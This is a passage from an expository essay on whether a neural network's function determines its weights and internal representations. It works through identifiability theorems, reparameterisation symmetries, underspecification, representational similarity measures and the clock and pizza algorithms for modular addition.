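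Charles Fefferman extended this to networks with any number of layers. In *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994), he proved that under generic conditions the function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, up to reordering and sign flips. Almost any randomly chosen weights would meet these conditions, which *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* lists. No weight or constant may be zero, and no two units in a layer may have constants with the same absolute value. The ratio of two weights on connections leaving the same unit must not be a fraction with a small denominator, where the cutoff for "small" depends on the size of the layer.

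Random weights meet Fefferman's conditions, but designed ones may not. For example, engineers set many weights to exactly zero when they remove connections to make a network smaller or easier to read. In *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2020) therefore dropped these conditions and allowed missing connections and connections that skip layers. They started from combinations of units that always add up to zero, such as tanh(t) + tanh(−t). Each gives a way to alter a network without changing its function. They proved that, for tanh networks in which every unit has a route to the output, these alterations produce every network that computes the same function.

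The choice of σ makes a great difference to the result. Vlačić and Bölcskei also consider a clipped ReLU, c(t), which equals t between 0 and 1 and stays flat outside that range. It satisfies

c(t) = ½ c(2t) + ½ c(2t − 1).

At t = 0.8, for example, the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.3. We can therefore replace one unit with two, replace one of those with two more, and continue indefinitely. For networks of this kind, the function doesn't even determine the number of units.

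### Following the creases of a ReLU network

The graph of an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs looks like a sheet of paper with straight folds between its linear regions. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) showed how to work out the weights from the folds.

Suppose a unit in the first hidden layer computes max(0, x + 2y − 1). It switches on along the line x + 2y = 1, where the slope of the network's output usually changes, forming a crease. Someone who finds this crease can infer that the unit's incoming weights and constant are 1, 2 and −1, or some multiple of these. A second-layer unit also produces a crease, but its inputs are the first layer's activations, so its crease bends wherever it crosses a first-layer crease. How much it bends determines the weight between the two units, up to rescaling.

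Rolnick and Körding turned this into an algorithm that only needs to run the network on chosen inputs. It tries inputs along random lines to find the points where the slope changes. Near each point, it finds the direction of the crease, then checks far away whether the crease is still straight. Creases that never bend belong to the first layer. The algorithm follows the others from bend to bend to recover the later layers, and this also reveals on which side of its crease each earlier unit is active.

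The algorithm was tested on small networks, both untrained and trained, including some that classified handwritten digits. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks, with very small errors, though it sometimes missed a small fraction of the second layer's weights. Adding noise to the outputs would make it fail.

Some of the missing weights are impossible to recover by any method. Suppose one unit is active only when x is above 1, and a unit in the next layer only when x is below 0. The earlier unit contributes nothing whenever the later one is active, so we can change the weight between them slightly without affecting the output. Rolnick and Körding's theorem excludes such cases by assuming, among other things, that the creases of any two connected units cross.

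This assumption limits the theorem in a way that is easy to miss. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, point out that Rolnick and Körding proved uniqueness only among networks that satisfy their assumptions. Another network might violate the assumptions and still compute the same function. Grillo and Montúfar also discuss a case, which they credit to Ramakrishnan, in which the creases don't reveal on which side a unit is active. A simple instance is

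max(0, x) + max(0, y) + max(0, −x − y).

Reversing the sign of every incoming weight leaves the function unchanged. At x = 2 and y = −1, for example, the three terms change from 2, 0 and 0 to 0, 1 and 1. The function stays the same because reversing a ReLU unit subtracts its input from its output, and the three inputs here add up to zero. If any one weight were slightly different, reversing the signs would change the function.

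### A general result and its limits

Grillo and Montúfar proved that, for any ReLU architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two units, there is an open set of weight settings that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. "Open" means that any small enough change to the weights of a setting in the set gives another setting in the set. They construct a network in which each layer's creases cross all those of the previous layer, and show that small changes to the weights preserve this arrangement. They then compare dimensions to rule out unusual settings elsewhere that happen to compute the same function.

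The result also gives the architecture's functional dimension, which is the largest number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. This can be smaller than the number of weights. In the two-weight network, raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 changes the product from 6 to 6.3, and so does raising the second from 3 to 3.15. Because the function depends only on the product, the functional dimension is one.

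For the ReLU architectures in the theorem, the functional dimension is the number of weights, including constants, minus the number of hidden units. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has six weights into the hidden layer, three constants in that layer, three weights out and one final constant, so its functional dimension is 13 − 3 = 10. Each hidden unit removes one dimension because rescaling makes one of its numbers arbitrary. Reordering the units does not reduce the dimension, since it only produces separate copies of the same setting.

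In larger networks this loss is tiny relative to the number of weights. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs has 79,510 weights and a maximum functional dimension of 79,410. At a setting that reaches this maximum, nearly any change to the weights changes the network's output on some input.

However, trained networks may not be near such a setting. The theorem proves only that the open set exists, and it could be a very small part of the space that training explores. Grillo and Montúfar list its size and distribution as an open question.

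They also found another open set, in which the function doesn't fully determine the weights even though no narrower version of the network could compute the same function. This requires at least two hidden layers, at least two units in every layer and at least four in the last hidden layer. In Sussmann's theorem, removing all the superfluous units also removes the redundancy, but here it doesn't.

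This redundancy comes from units that are always active. Suppose two ReLU units in the last hidden layer have values p and q, which are positive on every input, and contribute to two outputs as follows:

output 1 = 3p + q
output 2 = p + 2q.

Because these units never switch off, they behave like linear ones. We can therefore change the incoming weights of the unit that computed q so that it computes r = q + 0.5p instead. The outputs stay the same if we also change the outgoing weights:

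output 1 = 2.5p + r
output 2 = 2r.

Both units are needed, because the outputs depend on two different combinations of p and q. The unit with value p connects directly to output 2 in the original network but not in the altered one. A diagram of which units affect which outputs would therefore differ between the two networks, even though they compute the same function.

Special weights can also make it impossible to tell which layer a crease comes from. Grillo and Montúfar give a function of two inputs whose creases are three rays that meet at a point. They describe three networks that compute it, each producing a different ray in its first layer. Their theorem shows that this ambiguity has limits, because each architecture it covers has an open set of weight settings whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute.

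### A second network for the decay readings

In a linear network every unit behaves like the always-active ones, so the whole network has this freedom. The decay network shows how much this affects what we can read from its weights. It had one unit for each of two independent substances, with multipliers of 0.9 and 0.5, and its outputs were 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854.

A two-unit network can model a sample in which one substance turns into another. In one such network, unit 1 keeps 0.5 of its value each hour and passes 0.4 of it to unit 2, which keeps 0.9 of its own. The units start at 1 and 0, and their read-out weights are 2 and 1.

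| Hour | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.604 | 0.854 |

This network produces the same outputs as the original for as long as the two run, but it describes a sample that starts as a single parent substance. Each hour, half of the parent remains, 40% turns into a daughter substance and 10% escapes.

The read-out weights of 2 and 1 imply that the detector is twice as sensitive to the parent. Knowing that it is equally sensitive to both substances would not rule out the explanation, because the network can be rescaled to fit. If unit 1 starts at 2, passes on 0.2 of its value and has a read-out weight of 1, the outputs are the same. The network then describes two grams of the parent and a detector that responds equally to both substances.

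The two networks are related by a change of basis, which means that they describe the same changing state with different pairs of numbers. Unit 1 of the conversion network always has the value of unit 2 in the original. Its unit 2 has the value of the original unit 1 minus the original unit 2, so at hour two it is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. In general, if A is the matrix that updates the units and C is the list of read-out weights, we can choose any invertible matrix T and set

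```
new starting values  =  T × old starting values
new update matrix    =  T × A × T⁻¹
new read-out weights =  C × T⁻¹
```

where T⁻¹ undoes the effect of T. The outputs don't change, because each T meets a T⁻¹ and they cancel. With two units, T contains four numbers that we can choose almost freely. The network has eight weights, so the readings can fix only four quantities.

Two of these are the eigenvalues of the update matrix. An eigenvalue is a number by which the update multiplies some combination of unit values without changing its proportions. In the original network the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, because an update multiplies each unit's value by its own factor. The conversion network has the same eigenvalues. An update turns unit values of 0 and 1 into 0 and 0.9, and it turns values of 1 and −1 into 0.5 and −0.5.

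The readings alone are enough to calculate the eigenvalues. From hour two onward, every reading equals 1.4 times the previous one minus 0.45 times the one before that. At hour two, for example, 1.4 × 1.4 − 0.45 × 2 = 1.06. Four exact readings are enough to find 1.4 and 0.45, which are the sum and product of the eigenvalues, 0.9 and 0.5. The other two quantities the readings fix are the starting sizes of the output's slow and fast parts. Both are 1, since the output at hour t is 0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ.

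In the early 1960s the control theorist Rudolf Kalman proved that two minimal linear systems with the same input-output behaviour differ only by a change of basis. A system is minimal if no system with fewer internal variables can reproduce its behaviour. Kalman's result applies here because, as *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks* explains, the linear systems of control theory are recurrent networks without a nonlinear σ. Those systems start at zero and receive inputs, but we can treat the decay network's starting values as the effect of a single pulse of input.

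Minimality matters because extra units can add eigenvalues that have no effect on the output. Suppose we add a third unit to the decay network, with a multiplier of 0.7 and a read-out weight of zero. The network's update matrix now has 0.7 as an eigenvalue, but nothing in the readings corresponds to it. Overparameterised networks can have many such units, so we can't assume that every eigenvalue of a trained network reflects something in the data.

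A nonlinear σ removes most of this freedom. If every unit applies tanh, we can no longer mix the units arbitrarily, because tanh(a + b) is not tanh(a) + tanh(b). Theorists have proved that, under suitable conditions, the only freedom left in recurrent networks of this kind is to reorder the units and flip their signs.

### An experiment that tells the samples apart

An intervention could show whether the sample's two substances decay independently or one turns into the other, but further readings from an undisturbed sample could not. Suppose a chemist removes all of the fast-decaying substance at hour one, just before taking the reading. If the substances are independent, 0.9 of the slow one is left, and the readings at hours one and two are 0.9 and 0.81. If the fast substance turns into the slow one, only the 0.4 produced so far is left, and the readings are 0.4 and 0.36.

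The chemist has to carry out the removal on the sample itself. Setting a unit to zero in either network would give the same numbers, but they would show only what that network predicts the removal would do. An investigator who trained a network on the original readings and got the conversion network could zero a unit in it, get 0.4 and 0.36, and still be wrong about the sample.

The chemist still can't separate the amount of a substance from the detector's sensitivity to it using the readings alone, and would need to weigh the sample or calibrate the detector.

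### When the data leave the function open

All these theorems assume that we know the network's output on every possible input. Vlačić and Bölcskei note that knowing it only on a smaller set, such as a training sample, can only leave more freedom in the weights. In the seedling network, for example, unit 1 computes max(0, light) and has an outgoing weight of 2. We could change the unit to max(0, light + 1) and subtract 2 from the output. The two networks would differ only for negative hours of light, which no seedling can have. So we can't determine from the data where unit 1 switches on, although we could from the complete function.

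Researchers who search for equivalent weights by computer also have to rely on samples. Lengyel, Highnam and colleagues (2020), in *GENNI*, studied a ReLU network with four weights that computes

c × max(0, a × x) + d × max(0, b × x).

The researchers started from random weights, used ordinary training to match a given network's outputs on sampled inputs, and plotted the nearby weight settings that kept the error small. The plots showed the curved surfaces expected from rescaling, and two of them intersected, as expected from reordering. They also showed a hole that neither symmetry obviously explains. Even this tiny network can have further redundancy. If a and b are both positive, both units switch on at zero, and the function depends only on ac + bd. The method also counts networks as equivalent if they differ slightly on the samples or only on inputs it didn't sample.

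Machine-learning researchers call it "underspecification" when many different functions fit the available data about equally well. D'Amour and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at one rate and recover at another. Early in an outbreak, the number of cases grows at a rate equal to the difference between the two. Daily rates of 0.3 and 0.1 fit the early data as well as 0.6 and 0.4, since both give a growth rate of 0.2. But under the first pair about 94% of the population eventually catches the disease, and under the second about 58%.

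D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines things like the starting weights. The classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated photographs.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small language models to turn statements into questions. A model could turn "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark", where the first rule moves "can" and the second moves "will". With some mixtures of training sentences, models that differed only in their random seed learned different rules, although they did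 equally well on sentences like those in their training data.

These networks compute different functions, so no symmetry connects them. If Rolnick and Körding's method recovered the weights of one network perfectly, we would know which rule that network follows. But we couldn't conclude that the training data favoured this rule, since the same data also produced networks that follow the other one.

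### Quantities that stay the same

If a reading of the weights is supposed to depend on what the network does, it has to use invariants, which are quantities that have the same value for all weight settings related by a symmetry. Different kinds of network have different invariants.

| Part of the network | Arbitrary | Invariant |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Size of its incoming weights | Where it switches on, and the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight |
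| Tanh unit | Signs of its incoming weights | Sizes of its weights, and the sign of the product of an incoming and an outgoing weight |
| Attention head | Individual query and key weights | Product of the query and key matrices |
| Minimal linear recurrent network | Individual weights | Eigenvalues, and the size of each one's part in the output |

For example, large incoming weights don't show that a ReLU unit is important, because rescaling could make them as small as we like. The change in slope at the unit's crease is a better measure, because it depends on the incoming and outgoing weights together. In the seedling network, the change is −1.5 cm per hour of light, whether the two weights are 1 and −1.5 or 2 and −0.75. We could also rescale every unit so that its incoming weights have a standard overall size, as Rolnick and Körding did to compare their estimates with the true weights.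 We could then compare the outgoing weights, but the result would depend on that convention.

Rescaling multiplies all the weights in a fan-in by the same factor, so it doesn't change the fan-in's shape. O'Brien and Opie's comparison of fan-ins with colour spectra therefore doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, though in a tanh network a sign flip could turn the shape upside down.

Whether a missing connection means anything also depends on the kind of network. Reordering, rescaling and sign flips never turn a zero weight into a nonzero one, so if these are the only symmetries, every equivalent network of the same size has a corresponding zero. A change of basis can create or remove zeros, as it did when the conversion network gained a connection of 0.4. If training had produced the zeros between the units of the original decay network, they would not have been evidence that the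 substances decay independently.

Even an invariant can be misread as a property of one part of the process. In both decay networks, the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 are the fractions of the two substances that remain each hour, but a system can have these eigenvalues even if none of its parts retains those fractions. Suppose two connected tanks contain dye. Each hour, each tank keeps 70% of its dye, passes 20% to the other and loses 10%. If one tank starts with two grams and the other with none, a sensor in the first tank reads 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. The eigenvalues are again 0.9 and 0.5, although neither tank keeps 90% or 50% of its dye. The total amount of dye shrinks by a factor of 0.9 each hour, and the difference between the amounts in the two tanks shrinks by a factor of 0.5. We can infer from the readings that something in the system halves every hour, but we can conclude that it is a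 substance only if we already know that nothing flows back and forth between the parts.

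## Whether networks that behave alike are alike inside

Many symmetries change a network's activations as well as its weights, so two networks can give the same outputs while their hidden layers look different. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can compute exactly the same function even though their hidden layers are almost unrelated by a standard measure. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two language models give the same scores, a simple map converts the final hidden states of one into those of the other. These results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the network and use different standards of similarity.

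### Two solutions to a four-point task

Researchers often describe a hidden layer by its similarity matrix. They run the network on a set of inputs, record the layer's activations for each, and take the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. To compare two networks, they correlate the entries of the two matrices, much as Laakso and Cottrell correlated distances.

Theiss and colleagues use XOR, a task in which a network receives two numbers, each 1 or −1, and must output whether they differ. They trained 1,000 networks with two hidden ReLUs each, and 296 reached a very low error. These fell into six types in two families. Networks in one family respond only to the difference between the inputs, and those in the other only to their sum. Here is one type from each family, rescaled to make the arithmetic easier.

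```
Difference network, with s = (y − x)/2
  unit 1 = max(0, s)        unit 2 = max(0, s + 1)
  output = 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 + 0.5

Sum network, with t = (x + y)/2
  unit 1 = max(0, t + 1)    unit 2 = max(0, t)
  output = unit 1 − 2 × unit 2 − 0.5
```

A positive output means that the inputs differ.

| Input (x, y) | Units in the difference network | Units in the sum network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
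| (−1, −1) | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | −0.5 |

In the difference network, the similarity of the first and third inputs is 0 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2. In the sum network it is 0. The four inputs make six pairs, whose similarities are 0, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 2 in the difference network and 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 and 2 in the sum network. The correlation between these two lists is about −0.03, even though both networks solve the task.

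The two networks agree only on the four inputs in the task, so they are not yet an example of one function with two geometries. For the input (0, 0), for example, the difference network outputs −0.5 and the sum network outputs 0.5.

### Changing the geometry and keeping the function

Theiss and colleagues worked out how symmetries that leave a network's function unchanged affect the activations of a network with one hidden layer. They found that every symmetry they considered changes the activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, where a feature is one hidden unit's activations across all the inputs.

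A unit's contribution to the similarity between two inputs is the product of its activations for them. If we triple a ReLU's activations and divide its outgoing weight by three, its contribution becomes nine times as large. If we duplicate a unit and split its outgoing weight between the copies, its contribution doubles. We can also add a unit with an outgoing weight of zero, which contributes to every similarity without affecting the output.

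Suppose we add the sum network's two units to the difference network, make them ten times as large, and give them outgoing weights of zero. The enlarged network still computes the same function, but its six similarities are now 0, 2, 1, 100, 200 and 202. They correlate at −0.02 with the original difference network's similarities and at above 0.999 with those of the sum network, which computes a different function.

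Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations with any fixed reference grows as the network gets wider, up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. For 100 typical images with at least 99 pixels each, a ReLU network with 4,949 more hidden units than its function needs can be given a correlation arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 with any reference matrix, including one from brain recordings. A high correlation between a network and a brain therefore doesn't by itself show that they compute similar things.

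A fair criticism of this example is that the added units are idle, so it is unsurprising that they mislead us. This criticism fits Shea's requirement that a system must exploit a correspondence. A similarity matrix counts all activity equally, including activity that later layers ignore. But removing idle units would not solve the whole problem, since rescaling and duplication also change how much the useful features contribute.

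The result also bears on one explanation for why large networks often resemble one another. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins suggest that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that learn them can differ less. Theiss and colleagues reply that engineers tend to use larger networks for harder tasks, and the extra units can allow more differences. If large networks have similar geometries, task difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

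### Choosing the smallest weights

A preference for small weights may be another reason why networks that behave alike are alike inside. Theiss and colleagues show that the geometry can become unique if we choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares from all the settings that a function's symmetries allow.

Minimizing the sum of squared weights sets all the weights of a unit to zero if the unit doesn't affect the output. A ReLU unit that does affect the output must keep the product of its incoming and outgoing weights fixed, and the sum of their squares is smallest when the two are the same size. If the product is 4, weights of 1 and 4 give 1 + 16 = 17, while weights of 2 and 2 give 4 + 4 = 8. Once every unit is balanced, each feature counts in the similarity matrix in proportion to how strongly it contributes to the function.

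The proof requires some conditions, mainly because we can sometimes replace a ReLU with one that switches on from the opposite side and correct the difference elsewhere. The function has to determine how much of each feature comes from each side. All six types of XOR network satisfy this, so for each of the six functions, all the smallest-norm networks have the same similarity matrix, regardless of width.

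This extends a 2025 result on two-layer linear networks by three of the four researchers, Lukas Braun, Erin Grant and Andrew Saxe. They proved that two such networks can match in either function or geometry without matching in the other, and that a preference for small norms can prevent this. It was unclear whether the same would hold for nonlinear networks, which can compute many more functions and have different symmetries.

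We can't assume that training finds the smallest weights. Engineers often use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, but this competes with reducing errors. The resulting geometry also depends on what we minimise. Theiss and colleagues analyse a second rule that minimises the squared activations plus the squared outgoing weights, which generally gives the features different strengths. This rule sometimes has no solution. For example, if a unit is silent on every test input, we can keep lowering the total by increasing its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing ones. A function therefore has a unique geometry only relative to a rule for choosing weights.

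### When equal scores fix the final layer

Lee and Kondor's theorem concerns the last step of a language model. The model has already turned the text into a hidden state, a list of d numbers. A read-out matrix then turns this state into a score for every possible next token.

Suppose two models both have final states of d numbers and give identical scores for every text. Lee and Kondor prove that, under two conditions, a single invertible matrix converts each final state of one model into the corresponding state of the other. The states must span all d dimensions, and both read-out matrices must have rank d, meaning that any change to the state changes at least one score.

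The main idea of the proof is that we can calculate the second model's state from its scores if its read-out has rank d. Those scores are the same as the first model's, which are a linear function of the first model's state. So the second model's state is a linear function of the first's, and the same argument works in reverse. If the read-out adds a constant to each score, the map between the states can include a fixed shift. A linear map plus a shift is called an affine map. Lee and Kondor also cover the case where only the models' probabilities match, which allows all the scores for a text to shift by the same amount.

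Suppose two models each have a two-dimensional state and score two tokens. In model A, the first token's score is the first number in the state, and the second token's score is four times the second number. In model B, the scores are the two numbers themselves.

| Text | State in model A | State in model B | Scores in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1, 0 |
| Q | (1, 1) | (1, 4) | 1, 4 |
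| R | (3, 0) | (3, 0) | 3, 0 |

Multiplying the second number in each of model A's states by 4 gives model B's state for the same text. In model A, the nearest text to P is Q, which is 1 away, while R is 2 away. In model B, R is nearest because it is still 2 away, while Q is now 4 away. Someone who compared distances would conclude that the models organise the three texts differently, even though each model's state for a text can be calculated from the other's.

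Linear probes still work after this change if their weights are adjusted. If a probe on model A subtracts the second number from the first, a probe on model B gets the same result by subtracting a quarter of the second number. Lee and Kondor argue that claims about what a representation contains should not depend on the choice of coordinates. The claim that a linear probe can extract some property meets this standard, but the claim that one particular unit represents the property may not.

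Lee and Kondor's theorem fits with the work of Theiss and colleagues. The theorem allows rescaling a unit, because rescaling is an invertible linear map. Duplicating a unit makes two activations always equal, so the states no longer span every dimension. A unit with outgoing weights of zero breaks the rank condition, because it can change without changing any score. All the XOR networks already break that condition, because they have two or more hidden units and only one output. Language models usually have many more tokens than dimensions in their final state, so their read-outs can easily have full rank.

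Separately trained language models never agree exactly, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version, in which nearly equal scores imply nearly linear alignment. The possible error grows if some changes to the state only weakly affect the scores.

The theorem also covers only the last layer. In earlier layers, more nonlinear steps separate the activations from the scores, so the proof doesn't apply. Two models could compute matching final states in different ways.

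### Adding on a clock face

To study whether networks that behave alike are alike inside, researchers have trained many small networks on modular addition, which wraps around as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that networks seemed to use for this task, with 59 numbers instead of 12.

Both algorithms start by placing the numbers around a circle. With 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and has coordinates (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.866). The number 3 is at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

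The "clock" algorithm adds the angles. It can't do this directly, because the network stores coordinates, but trigonometry provides a way to do it by multiplying them:

```
cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
```

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1. The multiplications are difficult for ReLUs, but an attention head can do them.

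The "pizza" algorithm averages the two points instead. The average of (0.5, −0.866) and (0, 1) is (0.25, 0.067), which is inside the circle at an angle of 15°. Doubling the angle gives 30°, which is again the position of 1. The numbers 9 and 4 also add up to 1, and their average is (−0.25, −0.067), at 195°. Doubling this gives 390°, the same direction as 30°. All the pairs that add up to 1 have averages on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to recognise which line the average is on, or which pair of opposite pizza slices it is in. This requires something like an absolute value, which ReLUs can calculate easily.

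Averaging has a weakness. The numbers 1 and 7 are on opposite sides of the clock, so their average is the centre. So is the average of 2 and 8, even though 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. In general, the pizza algorithm's score for each possible answer is the clock's score multiplied by

|cos(half the angle between the two inputs)|.

For 10 and 3, which are 210° apart, this factor is only 0.26. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a pizza network to one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

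Zhong and colleagues used the factor to tell the algorithms apart. They trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another that always gave both inputs equal attention. In the network with equal attention, the scores depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, and the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. In the network with ordinary attention, the distance mattered much less. These tests concerned the algorithm as a whole and did not show how the ReLUs double the angle, which is one of its steps. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked this step by running that part of the network on every possible input.

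### One algorithm or two

The clock and pizza algorithms became a well-known counterexample to universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data learn similar solutions. Later work has tried to unify the two algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more general algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which can split modular addition into smaller problems. For example, to add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can divide the sum by 3 and by 4. The remainder is 1 each time, and 1 is the only number from 0 to 11 for which that is true. A prime modulus like 59 can't be split this way, but the networks do something similar. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on that circle,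 and combining several circles clearly singles out one number.

According to McCracken and colleagues, this theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. Their counts in trained networks matched this well. But they describe the common algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, which they say could include very different clock and pizza circuits.

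In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that the clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice." They grouped the first-layer units that belonged to the same circle and looked at the shape of their combined values before the ReLU. The values formed the same disc of averaged points in networks with equal attention, in those with ordinary attention, and even in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock.

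Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two numbers side by side instead of adding them first. These networks keep both angles, so their values form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The researchers still count this as the same kind of solution, because adding the coordinates of the two points turns the torus into the disc.

The evidence for a shared disc is strong, since it comes from hundreds of trained networks. It is less clear that the torus is the same solution. Lee and Kondor's maps are invertible, so they lose no information, but the map from the torus to the disc does lose some. The pair 1 and 7 and the pair 2 and 8 are at different points on the torus, but both are at the centre of the disc. This difference matters for knowing where a single circle will fail, even if all the networks share a more abstract algorithm.

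*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes the circles as combining by a kind of majority vote. Each unit belongs to one circle and gives the possible answers biased scores. With enough different units, the biases cancel and the right answer stands out. This fits McCracken and colleagues' account, though it describes how the units combine rather than how they narrow down the answer.

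Networks can carry out the same algorithm in different ways. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition with 31 numbers, using different learning rules, which are procedures for turning errors into weight changes. With some rules, the networks only memorised the examples, but with every rule that led them to learn addition in general, they found a solution based on circles. The researchers ran tests to rule out the pizza algorithm, so they evidently regard it as a separate algorithm.

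The solutions differed greatly in how many units they used. With Adam, a standard training method, the network used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in its first hidden layer. When Sager and colleagues changed the rule so that every unit received a learning signal of the same strength, it used about 254, and test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%. They based these counts on the units' outgoing weights, but a second measure that rescaling doesn't affect showed the same pattern. Networks that used more units were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random. Those that used fewer learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using their spare units.

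### Two networks that draw the same skull

Sager and colleagues' results suggest that how a network computes something affects what it can easily learn next. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar but broader argument, using networks that draw pictures.

Each of these networks draws a single image. It takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre and outputs the pixel's colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred images by choosing which ones to develop further. The program then made small changes to the network behind each chosen image, sometimes adding units or connections. One line of images led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, to produce another network that draws the same skull.

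Because the input is just a position, they could also draw each hidden unit's activations as an image. In the Picbreeder network, they found units with orderly patterns that built the skull step by step. In the network trained by gradient descent, the patterns were disorganised. They call the first kind a "unified factored representation", in which the network handles each regularity once and keeps independent things separate. They call the second a "fractured entangled representation", in which the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places and mixes it with others.

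We can see the difference by changing one weight at a time. Lehman and Stanley (2026), two of the same researchers, do this in a follow-up paper, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*. Varying one weight in the Picbreeder network smoothly opens the skull's mouth, while varying one in the other network distorts the picture with no clear pattern. The comparison in their figure is not quite even, because they chose the Picbreeder weight for its effect and describe the other as representative. They refer to Kumar and colleagues for fuller comparisons.

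Lehman and Stanley use the function |x| as a simpler example. Suppose one network computes k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), and another computes a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x). If k, a and b are all 1, both networks compute |x|. Changing k to 1.2 raises the outputs for 2 and −2 to 2.4. Changing a to 1.2 raises the output for 2 to 2.4 but leaves the output for −2 at 2. Only the first network has a single weight that controls the slope of both sides, although nobody could tell this from the original outputs.

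Internal differences between networks that behave alike matter when training continues. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks to change their output for part of the input range and then change it back, and checked how the output for the rest of the range changed. The unified networks forgot substantially less, on simple functions like |x| and on images, though they could still break if the new target was too far from the old one. This is good evidence that two networks can behave alike but respond differently to the same further training.

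But a unified representation isn't necessarily the correct one. Between −1 and 1, |x| is identical to part of a wave that goes up and down forever. One network might have a weight that controls the slope of a V, while another has a weight that controls the frequency of the wave. Lehman and Stanley accept that both could be unified, and data between −1 and 1 aren't enough to tell which is correct.

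The small scale of the image study limits what we can conclude from it, because each network only draws one picture. Kumar and colleagues treat these networks as an analogy for a large language model, and they call their paper a position paper, not a demonstration that large models are fractured. In Picbreeder, unlike in ordinary training, people chose the images, the networks grew over time, and different units could use different functions for σ, including some that make symmetry easy. The comparison therefore shows that a much tidier network is possible, but not which of these differences made it tidy. Kumar and colleagues also say that other ways of using gradient descent might avoid the problem.

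### What repeated training runs can show

One way to test a reading of a network's weights is to train the network again from different random starting weights and see whether the same solution appears. If it does, it probably wasn't an accident of one starting point, but a few runs can also agree by chance. Among the 296 successful XOR networks, 140 used the difference between the inputs and 156 used their sum. If we picked three at random, all three would use the same method about a quarter of the time. We might then conclude that the task requires that method, when about half of the networks used the other one.

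More runs would correct this mistake, unless they all shared a cause other than the task. Sager and colleagues found that the number of units in use varied little between random starts and a lot between learning rules. Someone who trained a hundred networks with Adam would find that they all used about 60% of the layer, and might infer that modular addition needs that many units. But the number changes with the learning rule, which shows that it comes from the training method. We therefore have to vary the architecture and the training method, as well as the starting weights, before attributing a property to the task.

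Disagreement between two runs can be just as misleading, because an affine map might convert one run's hidden states into the other's even if the distances between states differ. Failing a test that depends on arbitrary coordinates is therefore not a good reason to reject a reading. But if we also allow maps that lose information, as in the step from the torus to the disc, two networks can count as alike even though only one of them keeps certain inputs apart.

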